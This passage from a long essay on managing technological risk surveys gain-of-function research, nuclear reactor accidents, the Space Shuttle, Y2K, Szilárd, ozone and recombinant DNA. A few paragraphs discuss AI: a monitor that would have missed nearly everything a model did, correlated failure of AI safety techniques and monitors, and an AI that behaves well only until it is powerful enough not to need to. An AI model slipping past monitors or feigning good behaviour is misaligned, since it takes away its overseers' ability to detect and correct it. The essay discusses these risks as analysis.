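| 55% | 10.1% |
| 40% | 12.8% |

A delay shorter than the company's lead is therefore much safer than a longer one. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Companies within a country may be much closer together, which matters for a delay by one company alone, such as the one Anthropic announced in November 2026.

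The argument about careless rivals is also easy to abuse. Every company can think of itself as the careful one, so the same reasoning can persuade all of them to race. Fear of a rival can even start a dangerous programme. Worry about a German atomic bomb led to the Einstein–Szilárd letter, which helped start the American bomb programme.

### Research that creates the danger

In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before any trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, a programme meant to protect people from anthrax gave the attacker the spores and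 the skill to prepare them.

Research can also create a danger by accident. Nielsen gives the example of scientists who unintentionally engineered a mousepox virus that could kill mice vaccinated against the disease.

The longest dispute is about pathogens that researchers enhance on purpose. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters said such work shows health officials which mutations to watch for and helps them prepare vaccines. Opponents replied that an escaped virus could start the pandemic the research was meant to prevent, and that publishing the methods could help terrorists. The American government stopped funding some of these experiments in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017.

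Suppose such an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic, and a natural pandemic of the same size has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring. To offset the risk the experiment adds, what people learn from it has to lower the natural risk by roughly one hundredth, from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent. If the enhanced virus would kill ten times as many people as a natural one, the natural risk has to fall by a tenth, to 0.9 per cent.

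An experiment that passes this test may still be a poor choice. If researchers could learn nearly as much from a virus that cannot spread between people, the dangerous version's only advantage is the little extra it would teach them. Enhancing a pathogen is easiest to justify when no safer method would answer the question and health officials are ready to act on the answer. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts research among the better-managed sources of risk, but this is only limited reassurance because a single escape could kill millions.

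### False assurance

People may take more risks once a test has reassured them. Suppose each new strain of plastic-eating bacterium has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, and cautious companies release ten strains. On average, 0.1 of those will be dangerous. A new test that catches half of the dangerous strains lowers the chance to about 0.5 per cent for each strain that passes. But if the companies now feel confident enough to release thirty, the average rises to 0.15. This test raises the risk if companies respond by releasing more than twice as many strains as before, while a test that catches 90 per cent raises it only if they release more than ten times as many.

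The same could happen with AI. A monitor at Anthropic would have missed nearly everything Mythos 5 did. Staff who trusted a monitor like that might give a model access to systems they would otherwise have kept from it.

Companies can reduce this danger by measuring what their tests miss. The bacteria company could mix strains it knows are dangerous into the samples, without telling the laboratory which ones they are, and count how many pass.

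## Whether hazardous systems can be designed to be safe

Engineers who handle something dangerous seldom rely on one safeguard. Suppose the company keeps its plastic-eating bacterium in a tank, the tank stands in a sealed room, and the room's drain has a chlorine trap. Each barrier fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the bacterium gets past all three once in a million times (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100). But if the trouble starts once in 1,000 times with an earthquake that breaks all three, the bacterium escapes about once in 1,000 times. Making each barrier ten times as reliable would hardly change that figure, and neither would adding a fourth barrier unless it could survive the earthquake.

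In 1966, General Electric made the first serious calculation of this kind, estimating that one of its reactors had a one in a million chance of catastrophic failure each year. It assumed that each of three major subsystems would fail only once in a hundred years. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, compares this reasoning with what happened at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, which had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in any year, independently of the others, 12 of them would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years. In March 2011, a tsunami disabled 12 at once. The remaining generator, which used air for cooling instead of seawater, kept two of the reactors from melting down.

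Backups can also fail together from a cause much more ordinary than a tsunami. In 1969 American experts disagreed about how often a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when needed. E. P. Epler, who advised the government's reactor safety committee, estimated about one time in 1,000, allowing for an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect that affected all the backups together. Such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. General Electric estimated less than one in 400 trillion, a figure that a government adviser called "nonsense", according to Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

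The failure of one barrier can also break the next. Until 1966 American regulators counted on the containment building, a thick shell around the reactor, to hold in whatever escaped from a melted core. Reviewers then realised that the core of a large new reactor might melt through its vessel and breach the containment. General Electric proposed enough backup cooling to keep the core from ever melting. Clifford Beck, an adviser to the regulators, replied that the company was overlooking the value of "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective", and the Fukushima accident suggests he was right.

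AI developers have the same problem, as the example of the five checkpoints showed. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which ten safety techniques always fail together, so nine of them add nothing. Nobody knows how close real techniques come to this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software that AI models write, defend and test, cites evidence that different models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. A second AI monitor may therefore add less protection than a cruder safeguard of another kind, such as an unplugged network cable.

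### Normal accidents and high reliability

On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a pump failure cut off the water that carried heat away from one of the reactors. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and little radiation escaped.

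The American sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on this accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however many warnings and safeguards engineers add. These systems are complex, meaning their parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure spreads to other parts before anyone can step in. Perrow counts a nuclear plant as both. He counts a dam as tightly coupled but not complex, and a university as complex but loosely coupled, since another lecturer can take an absent teacher's class.

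Adding a safeguard can make a system less safe, because it is one more part that can interact with the others. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine began with a test of a safety system. Perrow also thought nobody could organise such a plant well, because operators must use their own judgement to handle unexpected faults but must also be under strict central control because of tight coupling. He concluded that people should give up nuclear power.

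Researchers at Berkeley replied by studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, including the US Navy's aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that leaders put safety ahead of output, and that staff rehearsed constantly and checked each other's work. In an emergency, authority could pass to whoever understood the problem. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop flight operations. So Perrow's conflict between central control and local judgement has at least a partial solution.

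These examples may be easier cases than a reactor, though. Controllers keep aircraft miles apart, which loosens the coupling, and planes can circle or land elsewhere if an airport closes. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the Berkeley group's conclusions have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. The group also chose organisations with good records, which excluded any that had the same habits but suffered a bad accident, so it is hard to know how much the habits contributed to their safety.

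Perrow's theory has a different weakness. He held that accidents were inevitable but didn't say how often they would happen, so one accident every decade and one every million years would both fit his theory.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The weapons were a good test because the system was complex and tightly coupled. The armed forces also had discipline, money and every reason to be careful, as the Berkeley researchers recommended. No weapon had ever exploded by accident, which seemed to favour the Berkeley view. Sagan searched the records for near-accidents and found several that outsiders had not known about.

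One false alarm happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which seems to have been a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

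In another case, the air force kept a B-52 bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, as a backup. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. In January 1968 a fire broke out on board, and the plane crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs. Their conventional explosives went off but did not set off a nuclear explosion. If the plane had hit the radar station and a bomb had exploded fully, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber and detected a nuclear blast. An aircraft meant to prevent false alarms would have given them good reason to think an attack had begun.

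Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. *Limits of safety*, his short summary of the research, gives three reasons: extra safety devices often create hidden shared failures, tight coupling spreads a failure quickly, and people with their own interests to protect learn less from near-accidents than they should. Something did stop every one of these incidents, as a defender of the Berkeley view can answer, but in Wisconsin it was a man in a car and at Thule it was partly where the plane came down. Sagan's cases show that the safeguards failed in ways their designers had not foreseen, though, as with Petrov's false alarm, not how close any failure came to war.

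### What reactors have shown

Commercial reactors offer better evidence because their worst accidents have happened. Before any of these accidents, estimates of the danger varied enormously. In the mid-1960s one contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission said that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. Another estimate put the chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion a year. Regulatory staff decided that the numbers were useless, and the commission did not publish them.

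In 1972 the commission hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, to do better. His team drew fault trees, which start from an accident and work back through every combination of failed pumps, valves and power supplies that could cause it. From the failure rates of the parts, they calculated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of a reactor's operation. Their 1975 report drew fierce criticism, and early in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now regulated reactors, partly rejected it. The Three Mile Island accident followed, and Wellock points out that the report had identified key weaknesses that led to it. According to an NRC history, fault trees also uncovered unexpected weaknesses, but the odds they gave were realistic only if engineers had enough data and could imagine the important sequences of failures.

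Three groups have since compared estimates like Rasmussen's with the accident record. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) counts four core melts in power reactors: one in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) leaves out the Scottish melt but counts Fukushima three times, because three reactors melted there. Raju also counts Fukushima three times and adds smaller melts in France and East Germany.

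| Source | Core-damage accidents | Years of reactor operation | Rate per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen's calculation | – | – | 1 in 20,000 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues | 5 | About 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |

If Rasmussen's rate had applied to every reactor in the world, there would have been less than a 1 per cent chance of four or more core melts by the end of 2011. But Rasmussen studied American reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design without a Western-style containment building. American power reactors had one core melt in a combined 3,700 or so years of operation. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of at least one in that time was about 17 per cent, so the American record is not strong evidence against his estimate. Raju quotes the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission as putting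 the chance of a nuclear accident there at "1-in-infinity", and the worldwide record is much stronger evidence against that claim.

In *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016), Rose and Sweeting say that their results support Perrow. The results are at least compatible with his theory, but an accident rate above the forecast could also mean that engineers overlooked floods, which would be much easier to fix than a problem no design can solve.

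### Fewer accidents, but some very large ones

Core melts are too rare to show a trend, so *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) also includes smaller accidents. It measures each accident by its cost, including a dollar value for any deaths. The rate of accidents costing more than $20 million has fallen since the 1970s, with a sharp drop after Chernobyl. It has reached about 0.003 per reactor per year, or just over one accident a year worldwide.

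After Three Mile Island, the median cost of a nuclear accident fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the most expensive accidents became far more expensive than the rest. In a 2015 draft, Wheatley and colleagues fitted a curve to the later accidents, on which accidents at least ten times as costly are only about 3.5 times rarer. For every 100 accidents that cost at least $100 million, about 28 would cost at least $1 billion and 8 would cost at least $10 billion. The rarest accidents therefore account for most of the damage. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 accidents combined. Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50 per cent chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, not counting any improvements made in response to Fukushima.

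They suggest that the reforms after Three Mile Island suppressed moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones. The first claim is well supported, although they note that plants probably also began reporting more small accidents, which alone would lower the median. The second claim depends heavily on two disasters. Cost is also a rough measure of harm. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), by the same three researchers, puts the damage from Fukushima at $166 billion and the immediate deaths at 573 or more, all from the evacuation.

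The data also have problems. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no historical list of accidents, so researchers rely on newspapers, company filings and regulators' papers. In an earlier version of such a list, Rose and Sweeting found 54 accidents in the United States, compared with about 15 expected from the rate in other countries. This may be because American reactors are worse or because American accidents are easier to find out about. Some nuclear experts object to the whole approach, because every reactor is different and engineers change other reactors after each accident. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers face the same difficulty with companies that learn from their losses, but still find stable patterns.

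Two of the three researchers later got a more reassuring result with a different method. In the 2018 paper, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues used near misses. For each one, an analyst estimates the chance that it would have damaged the core. Adding up these chances and dividing by the years of operation gives a yearly rate, as in the earlier example of near misses with nuclear war. By this method, the rate at American reactors has fallen about a hundredfold since Three Mile Island. The average since 1980 is about 1 in 17,000 a year, close to Rasmussen's figure. If we assume a more cautious rate of 1 in 10,000 and an average cost of $100 billion per accident, accidents would add about a tenth of a cent to the cost of a kilowatt-hour. The damage from fossil fuels is several times greater per kilowatt-hour.

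This method draws on many more events, but it depends on the fault trees it is supposed to check. Between 2000 and 2010, the NRC's models failed to capture 30 per cent of the significant near misses in the United States. The method may also miss the most important kind of event, the rare one that nobody designed for.

Ayoub and Sornette (2022), in *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power risks*, used a larger collection of near misses and attributed 95 per cent of the risk to external factors. They calculated that designs focused on these factors could reduce accidents on the scale of Fukushima to about one in 300 years worldwide. If they are right, the hidden interactions inside the plant that most worried Perrow are a smaller problem than earthquakes and floods, which engineers can identify in advance. But identifying these hazards isn't enough. Fukushima's owner calculated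 in 2008 that a tsunami there could be more than 15 metres high, and did not raise its defences in time.

### Aircraft and the Space Shuttle

Airlines operate more than 30 million flights a year, so a fault that affects one flight in a million occurs about 30 times a year. Usually the plane lands safely, and investigators can examine it, question the crew and warn other airlines. With about 400 nuclear reactors in the world, a fault that affected one reactor in a million each year would occur about once in 2,500 years.

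The difference matters just as much for proving that something is safe. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure happens less than once in a million trials, engineers need about 3 million trials without one. Airlines make that many flights in five weeks. Around 1970, American regulators had an informal limit of 1 in 10 million a year for accidents such as a failed emergency shutdown. Wellock remarks that confirming such a figure would take generations. For the same 95 per cent confidence, 400 reactors would have to run for 75,000 years without such an accident.

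Aviation experts can still be overconfident about parts and systems. Aviation Week (2023) describes a hypothetical expert who promises a one-in-a-million chance of losing an aircraft's angle-of-attack system, which measures the angle at which the wings meet the air. It advises readers to distrust any such figure. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a false reading from a single sensor of this type could make software push the nose down. This caused two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The aviation industry is good at learning, but it corrected this fairly simple mistake only after the second crash, when regulators grounded the aircraft and Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors.

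NASA's Space Shuttle flew only 24 times before *Challenger* was lost in 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the disaster, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to fail. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers said roughly 1 in 100 and managers said 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one, and he asked what explained their "fantastic faith in the machinery".

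The shuttles eventually flew 135 times, and NASA lost two of them. The chance of losing at least two was about 39 per cent if the engineers' figure was right, and about one in a million if the managers' was.

Each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. Cold makes rubber worse at sealing, so the cold morning of the *Challenger* launch weakened both. Earlier flights had returned safely with damaged seals, and managers took this as evidence of a margin of safety, although the design did not allow for any damage. Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little reason to expect to survive the next. An organisation learns little from near misses if it treats them as successes. NASA had seen foam strike other shuttles without serious consequences before it lost *Columbia* in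 2003, after a piece of insulating foam hit its wing.

Feynman also contrasted the shuttle's main engines with ordinary aircraft engines. Aircraft engineers first test the materials, then parts such as bearings, and then the whole engine, so they find most faults while they are still easy to understand and cheap to correct. NASA designed the shuttle engine and put it together all at once. When a turbine blade cracked, it was harder to find out why and more expensive to change the design.

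### When the first failure could be the last

Design has worked best where failures are frequent, small and visible, where the barriers differ enough that one event can't defeat them all, and where people have time to stop. It also needs managers who will listen when an engineer finds a fault. Commercial aviation usually has all of these. Reactors have had to learn from a few large accidents. The 2015 draft by Wheatley and colleagues lists some of the changes that followed:

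| Accident | What engineers changed |
|---|---|
| EBR-I, Idaho, 1955 | They required designs in which the reaction slows as power rises |
| Windscale, England, 1957 | They adopted several barriers against radioactive releases as a general principle |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | They built full simulators of control rooms and rewrote the emergency instructions |
| Fukushima, 2011 | They began designing reactors that can stay cool for long periods without mains or generator power |

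If the first accident had killed everyone, nobody would have made any of these changes, and survival would have depended on how safe reactors were at the start. The NRC estimated that between 1969 and 1979 each American reactor had about a 1 in 430 chance of core damage per year. American reactors ran for about 860 reactor-years before 1980, so on that estimate they had only about a 1 in 7 chance of avoiding a core melt. Even the later rate of 1 in 17,000 would mean a core melt somewhere in the world about every 40 years, which is tolerable only because people survive core melts.

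Engineers can meet some of the conditions for safe design without first experiencing a full-scale failure. They can test parts separately, as they do with aircraft engines, and choose barriers that fail for different reasons. They can also build in a physical limit that works even if no one notices a problem, such as a reaction that slows as it heats up or a bacterium that starves in the sea. But they can't check the finished system against its own record of disasters, and their list of possible causes may leave out one that matters, such as an earthquake. A company using that list could still calculate the risk of disaster as one in a million.

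Small failures are common in AI, and developers can usually stop a model and correct it. It is much less clear that their safeguards fail independently of one another. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several overlapping layers of protection but says they will probably be insufficient on their own. Carlsmith worries that an AI system might behave well only until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to, a problem that reactors don't have. If he is right, a long record of safe tests is weaker evidence of safety for an AI system than for a mechanical part such as a valve.

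## Past attempts to prevent a foreseen catastrophe

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, after companies and governments had spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion fixing the year 2000 problem in their computers. That outcome could mean that the repairs prevented a disaster or that there was never much of a disaster to prevent. Telling which is true requires knowing the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the repairs. This case offers more evidence than most, because nearly 200 countries faced the same danger at the same moment.

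### The year 2000 computer problem

In the 1960s programmers saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits, which meant a computer could mistake 2000 for 1900. Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, gives the early example of a 104-year-old woman in Winona, in the United States, who was invited to join an infant class because she was born in "88". People feared that computers in power stations, banks and telephone networks would all make such mistakes at once.

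One way to estimate the counterfactual is to compare countries that spent a lot with countries that spent little. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which worked under the United Nations, did this for 1999. It used telephone lines as a rough measure of how many digital systems a country had:

| Country | Spending in 1999 | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | About $195 |
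| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

None of the three had serious trouble. In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) concludes from such comparisons that most of the money was wasted. Italy's official Y2K committee did not meet until February 1999, and the country repaired only its critical systems. Many small businesses in countries that spent more did nothing to prepare, and they reopened in January with few problems. Quiggin thinks most organisations should have waited and fixed whatever broke, a policy he calls "fix on failure".

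But multinational companies had been working with Italy's main utilities for some time, according to Umpleby (2001) in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, and apparently no one had thought to inform the government. When the Italian coordinator began asking the utilities about their progress, they told him, "It's been fixed." Late starters also had better tools. In 1996 it cost $1 to $2 to repair a line of business software, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. Instead it fell to a few pennies, because early starters had paid for programs that automated most of the repairs.

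Italy's experience shows what happens when one country does little while others do a great deal. An unvaccinated child in a school where everyone else has had the measles vaccine will probably stay healthy, but that doesn't show that measles is harmless. Quiggin replies that if borrowing from the Americans worked so well, Australia should have borrowed too. That is good advice for any one country, but every country can't follow it, because someone has to do the work that the others borrow.

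Russia is no better as a comparison. Some of its power plants had faulty automatic controls, and staff ran the plants by hand. Foreign engineers helped repair essential equipment. *A Y2K Point of View on Economic and Cultural Developments* (Pozdniakov and Umpleby, 2000) found that Russia and the United States reached the same outcome for different reasons. Elsewhere, many organisations turned their clocks back, which postponed the fault without fixing it (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, *Y2K Aftermath*, 2000).

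Better evidence came from engineers who set a system's clock forward and watched what happened. This is about as close as anyone can get to seeing what would have happened without repairs. In 1997 Chrysler ran this test at a car factory in Michigan, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. In 1998 a Swedish utility tried it on a nuclear reactor's computers, which shut the reactor down. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. Only 83 of them used dates, and about three of those had a fault.

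The danger was therefore real, but it affected far fewer small devices than people had feared. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips, the tiny computers inside lifts and pumps, to fail. By the end of 1999, tests had reduced the estimate by a factor of at least 2,000, to 0.001 per cent. The Senate committee still judged the spending necessary, because the early evidence was alarming and the tests came late. One can accept that judgement and still think, with hindsight, that much of the checking was useless.

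Fixing things after they fail also works only if someone notices the failure. A laboratory computer that served nine British hospitals began to miscalculate pregnant women's ages in January 2000, and more than 150 women got wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. Nobody realised until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

The market research firm IDC estimated that hype had added $70 billion to the cost, Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald*. That is a little over a fifth of the $320 billion IDC estimated for the total. The head of New Zealand's programme objected that the countries IDC had looked at, such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, depended much less on computers. Nobody has settled the matter. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* says that the Senate report avoided any deep inquiry into whether the money was well spent,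 and that people who had worried about the problem seemed embarrassed afterwards.

Quiggin has a good explanation for why organisations might overspend. A manager who recommended waiting would save the company some money if all went well, but would take the blame if anything failed. A manager who recommended checking everything risked nothing, because people could credit the checking if no failures came. This is the opposite of the bias that Healy and Malhotra found among voters, who give politicians no credit for preparedness. Which bias is stronger probably depends on whether a particular person will be blamed on a particular date, and everybody knew the date for the year 2000 problem.

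### Szilárd and the atomic bomb

H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) describes atomic bombs that, unlike real ones, go on burning indefinitely where they fall. At the time, almost no scientists thought such a weapon was possible. In September 1933, *The Times* reported a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, said that anyone who hoped for power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". According to Hargittai's *Leo Szilard*, the Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd was thinking about this speech while waiting at a London traffic light. He realized that if an atom absorbed one neutron and gave off two, those two could set off two more atoms, and so on. About 80 such doublings would split every nucleus in half a kilogram of uranium.

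Szilárd filed a patent on the idea in 1934 and asked the British government to keep it secret. The War Office refused, but the Admiralty accepted in 1936. His purpose is not clear. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom Katja Grace interviewed for her 2015 study of Szilárd, thinks he hoped to interest the British authorities and never expected a patent to hinder the Germans. MIRI's *New report* summarises the study's findings, including that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

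Szilárd did not yet know which element could sustain a chain reaction, and nobody had discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus. According to the historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, British physicists thought Szilárd's idea unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. Wellerstein calls Szilárd "half-crank and half-visionary" in Grace, *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. Rutherford's judgement was sound for the reactions known in 1933, but he was wrong to treat a gap in the known physics as a permanent obstacle.

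When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilárd immediately asked his colleagues to keep related results quiet. Enrico Fermi, the best nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied, "Nuts!" Szilárd later explained that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions.

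By March, experiments at Columbia had shown that fission does release neutrons, and Germany had occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilárd and his friends proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the results privately. Fermi disliked the plan but accepted a majority vote, and Columbia held back its papers. Leading British physicists agreed to help, and Niels Bohr drafted instructions for his institute in Copenhagen.

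The plan failed in Paris. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team had been told to expect a cable if the Americans decided on secrecy, and for weeks no cable came. When it came, the team mistakenly believed that an American news agency had already revealed the secret. The agency had described a different, harmless effect. The French also doubted that every laboratory would keep the agreement, and feared losing credit and research money to any that broke it. They published in April, estimating that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Germany and Britain wrote to their governments within weeks.

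Perhaps secrecy could not have lasted anyway. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that after the news of fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each independently thought of a chain reaction within about a week. Only two people had thought of it in the previous six years.

A later and smaller act of secrecy may have mattered more. In 1940 Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. Szilárd asked him not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, but the head of the Columbia group eventually told him to keep the measurement secret. German scientists then mismeasured carbon's absorption, gave up on carbon, and spent the war trying to get enough heavy water instead. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Grace, who is more doubtful, concludes that Szilárd's efforts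 probably slowed the German project but may have made little difference, because it ended up far behind for other reasons.

In August 1939 Szilárd persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt by letter that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee, a much smaller effort than the American bomb programme, which people often credit the letter with starting. Wellerstein says that another part of the government would soon have formed a similar committee, and that the bomb would probably have arrived at about the same time without the letter. American policy changed because of a British report of 1941 which argued that a bomb was feasible. The chairman of Roosevelt's committee filed the report without showing it to his scientists, and a physicist from the British programme had to fly over to find out why nobody had answered. Ord calculates that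 the United States spent about $15 million on the work in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the last three.

Szilárd warned about as early as anyone could, at almost no cost, and achieved little. To prevent a world in which only Hitler had the bomb, he encouraged his own side to build one. In 1945 he organised a petition of 70 scientists against dropping it on Japan, but that also failed.

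### Ozone

In January 1972 the chemist Sherwood Rowland heard that the air contained about as much CFC gas as industry had ever produced, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning*. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans and refrigerators because the gases hardly react with anything. Rowland and his colleague Mario Molina worked out that CFCs must therefore drift upwards until strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Each chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Rowland and Molina published their theory in 1974.

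Critics of technological warnings have since been compared to the chemical executive who reportedly called this theory science fiction. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* (1997) says that the chairman of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, called it "a science fiction tale", "a load of rubbish" and "utter nonsense" in a trade magazine of 16 July 1975. EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster* says that "a senior DuPont official" called it "pure science fiction". Both campaign groups quote the remark at second hand, and their wording differs. Somebody senior at DuPont probably did say something similar, but the exact wording is uncertain.

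The company's public position was more careful. Two weeks before the reported remark, it had said in a *New York Times* advertisement that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by depleting ozone. In 1988, it announced that it would stop making them.

In the meantime the United States and a few other countries phased out CFCs in most spray cans, and DuPont later acknowledged that this kept world production below its 1974 peak until 1983. Estimates of the eventual loss of ozone fell from about 16 per cent in a 1979 report by the American National Academy of Sciences to only 2 to 4 per cent in its 1984 report. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. None of the models had predicted this, because they left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds.

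Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Research flights over Antarctica, still under way when they signed, produced what RealClimate calls definitive evidence that chlorine was to blame for the ozone hole. Later amendments turned the halving into a ban. According to the Cry Wolf Project, DuPont testified in January 1990 that ending production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". Rich countries had ended nearly all production by the start of 1996, and no such disruption followed. DuPont's warning was a false alarm about the cost of prevention, a kind that people who count false alarms seldom include. A Canadian government study in 1997 put the treaty's total cost up to 2060 at about $235 billion.

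It is unusually clear what would have happened without regulation, because chemists can measure the reactions in a laboratory and calculate what more chlorine would do. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world in which unregulated production of these gases had grown by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065, and the skin-burning strength of summer sunlight in the northern middle latitudes had more than doubled since 1980.

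That simulation is not a realistic forecast of what would have happened without the treaty. It assumes that production grows by 3 per cent a year, doubling about every 23 years, and that this continues for decades while the ozone layer visibly deteriorates. Governments would have acted at some point, so the realistic alternative to the Montreal Protocol was a later treaty. A 2015 simulation by Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues covers a shorter period and so depends less on this assumption. In it, the Antarctic hole is already about 40 per cent larger by 2013 without the treaty. Some CFCs stay in the air for a century, so even a ten-year delay would have done harm that lasted for generations. Of all these cases, ozone depletion is the strongest candidate for a disaster that people foresaw and prevented.

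### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus can cause tumours in rodents. A colleague, Robert Pollack, pointed out that if the bacteria escaped, they might spread a cause of cancer from person to person, and Berg put off the experiment.

By 1974 joining DNA from different species had become much easier. That July, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and giving them the DNA of animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar, on the California coast, and replaced the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments.

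As one of the precautions, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss bred a strain of *E. coli* that could not live without substances missing from the human gut. This closely resembles the nutrient dependence in the plastic-eating bacterium example. The work took much longer than people at Asilomar had expected, and the first strains were so weak that other scientists found them hard to work with. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the American research, required anyone it funded to follow the precautions.

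No disaster followed, but it is doubtful that one would have followed anyway. James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but soon regretted it and came to regard the danger as imaginary. In the late 1970s NIH researchers tested the danger by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The mice either did not become infected or became infected far less easily than with the virus itself.

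Even better evidence came from 1979 onward, as the NIH relaxed most of the rules and the number of experiments grew enormously. If the ordinary experiments of 1974 had been as dangerous as some people feared, that growth should have led to at least a few outbreaks, but nobody has traced one to them. This doesn't show that the most worrying experiments were safe, because those stayed under strict control. The later dispute about enhanced bird flu concerns work of that kind.

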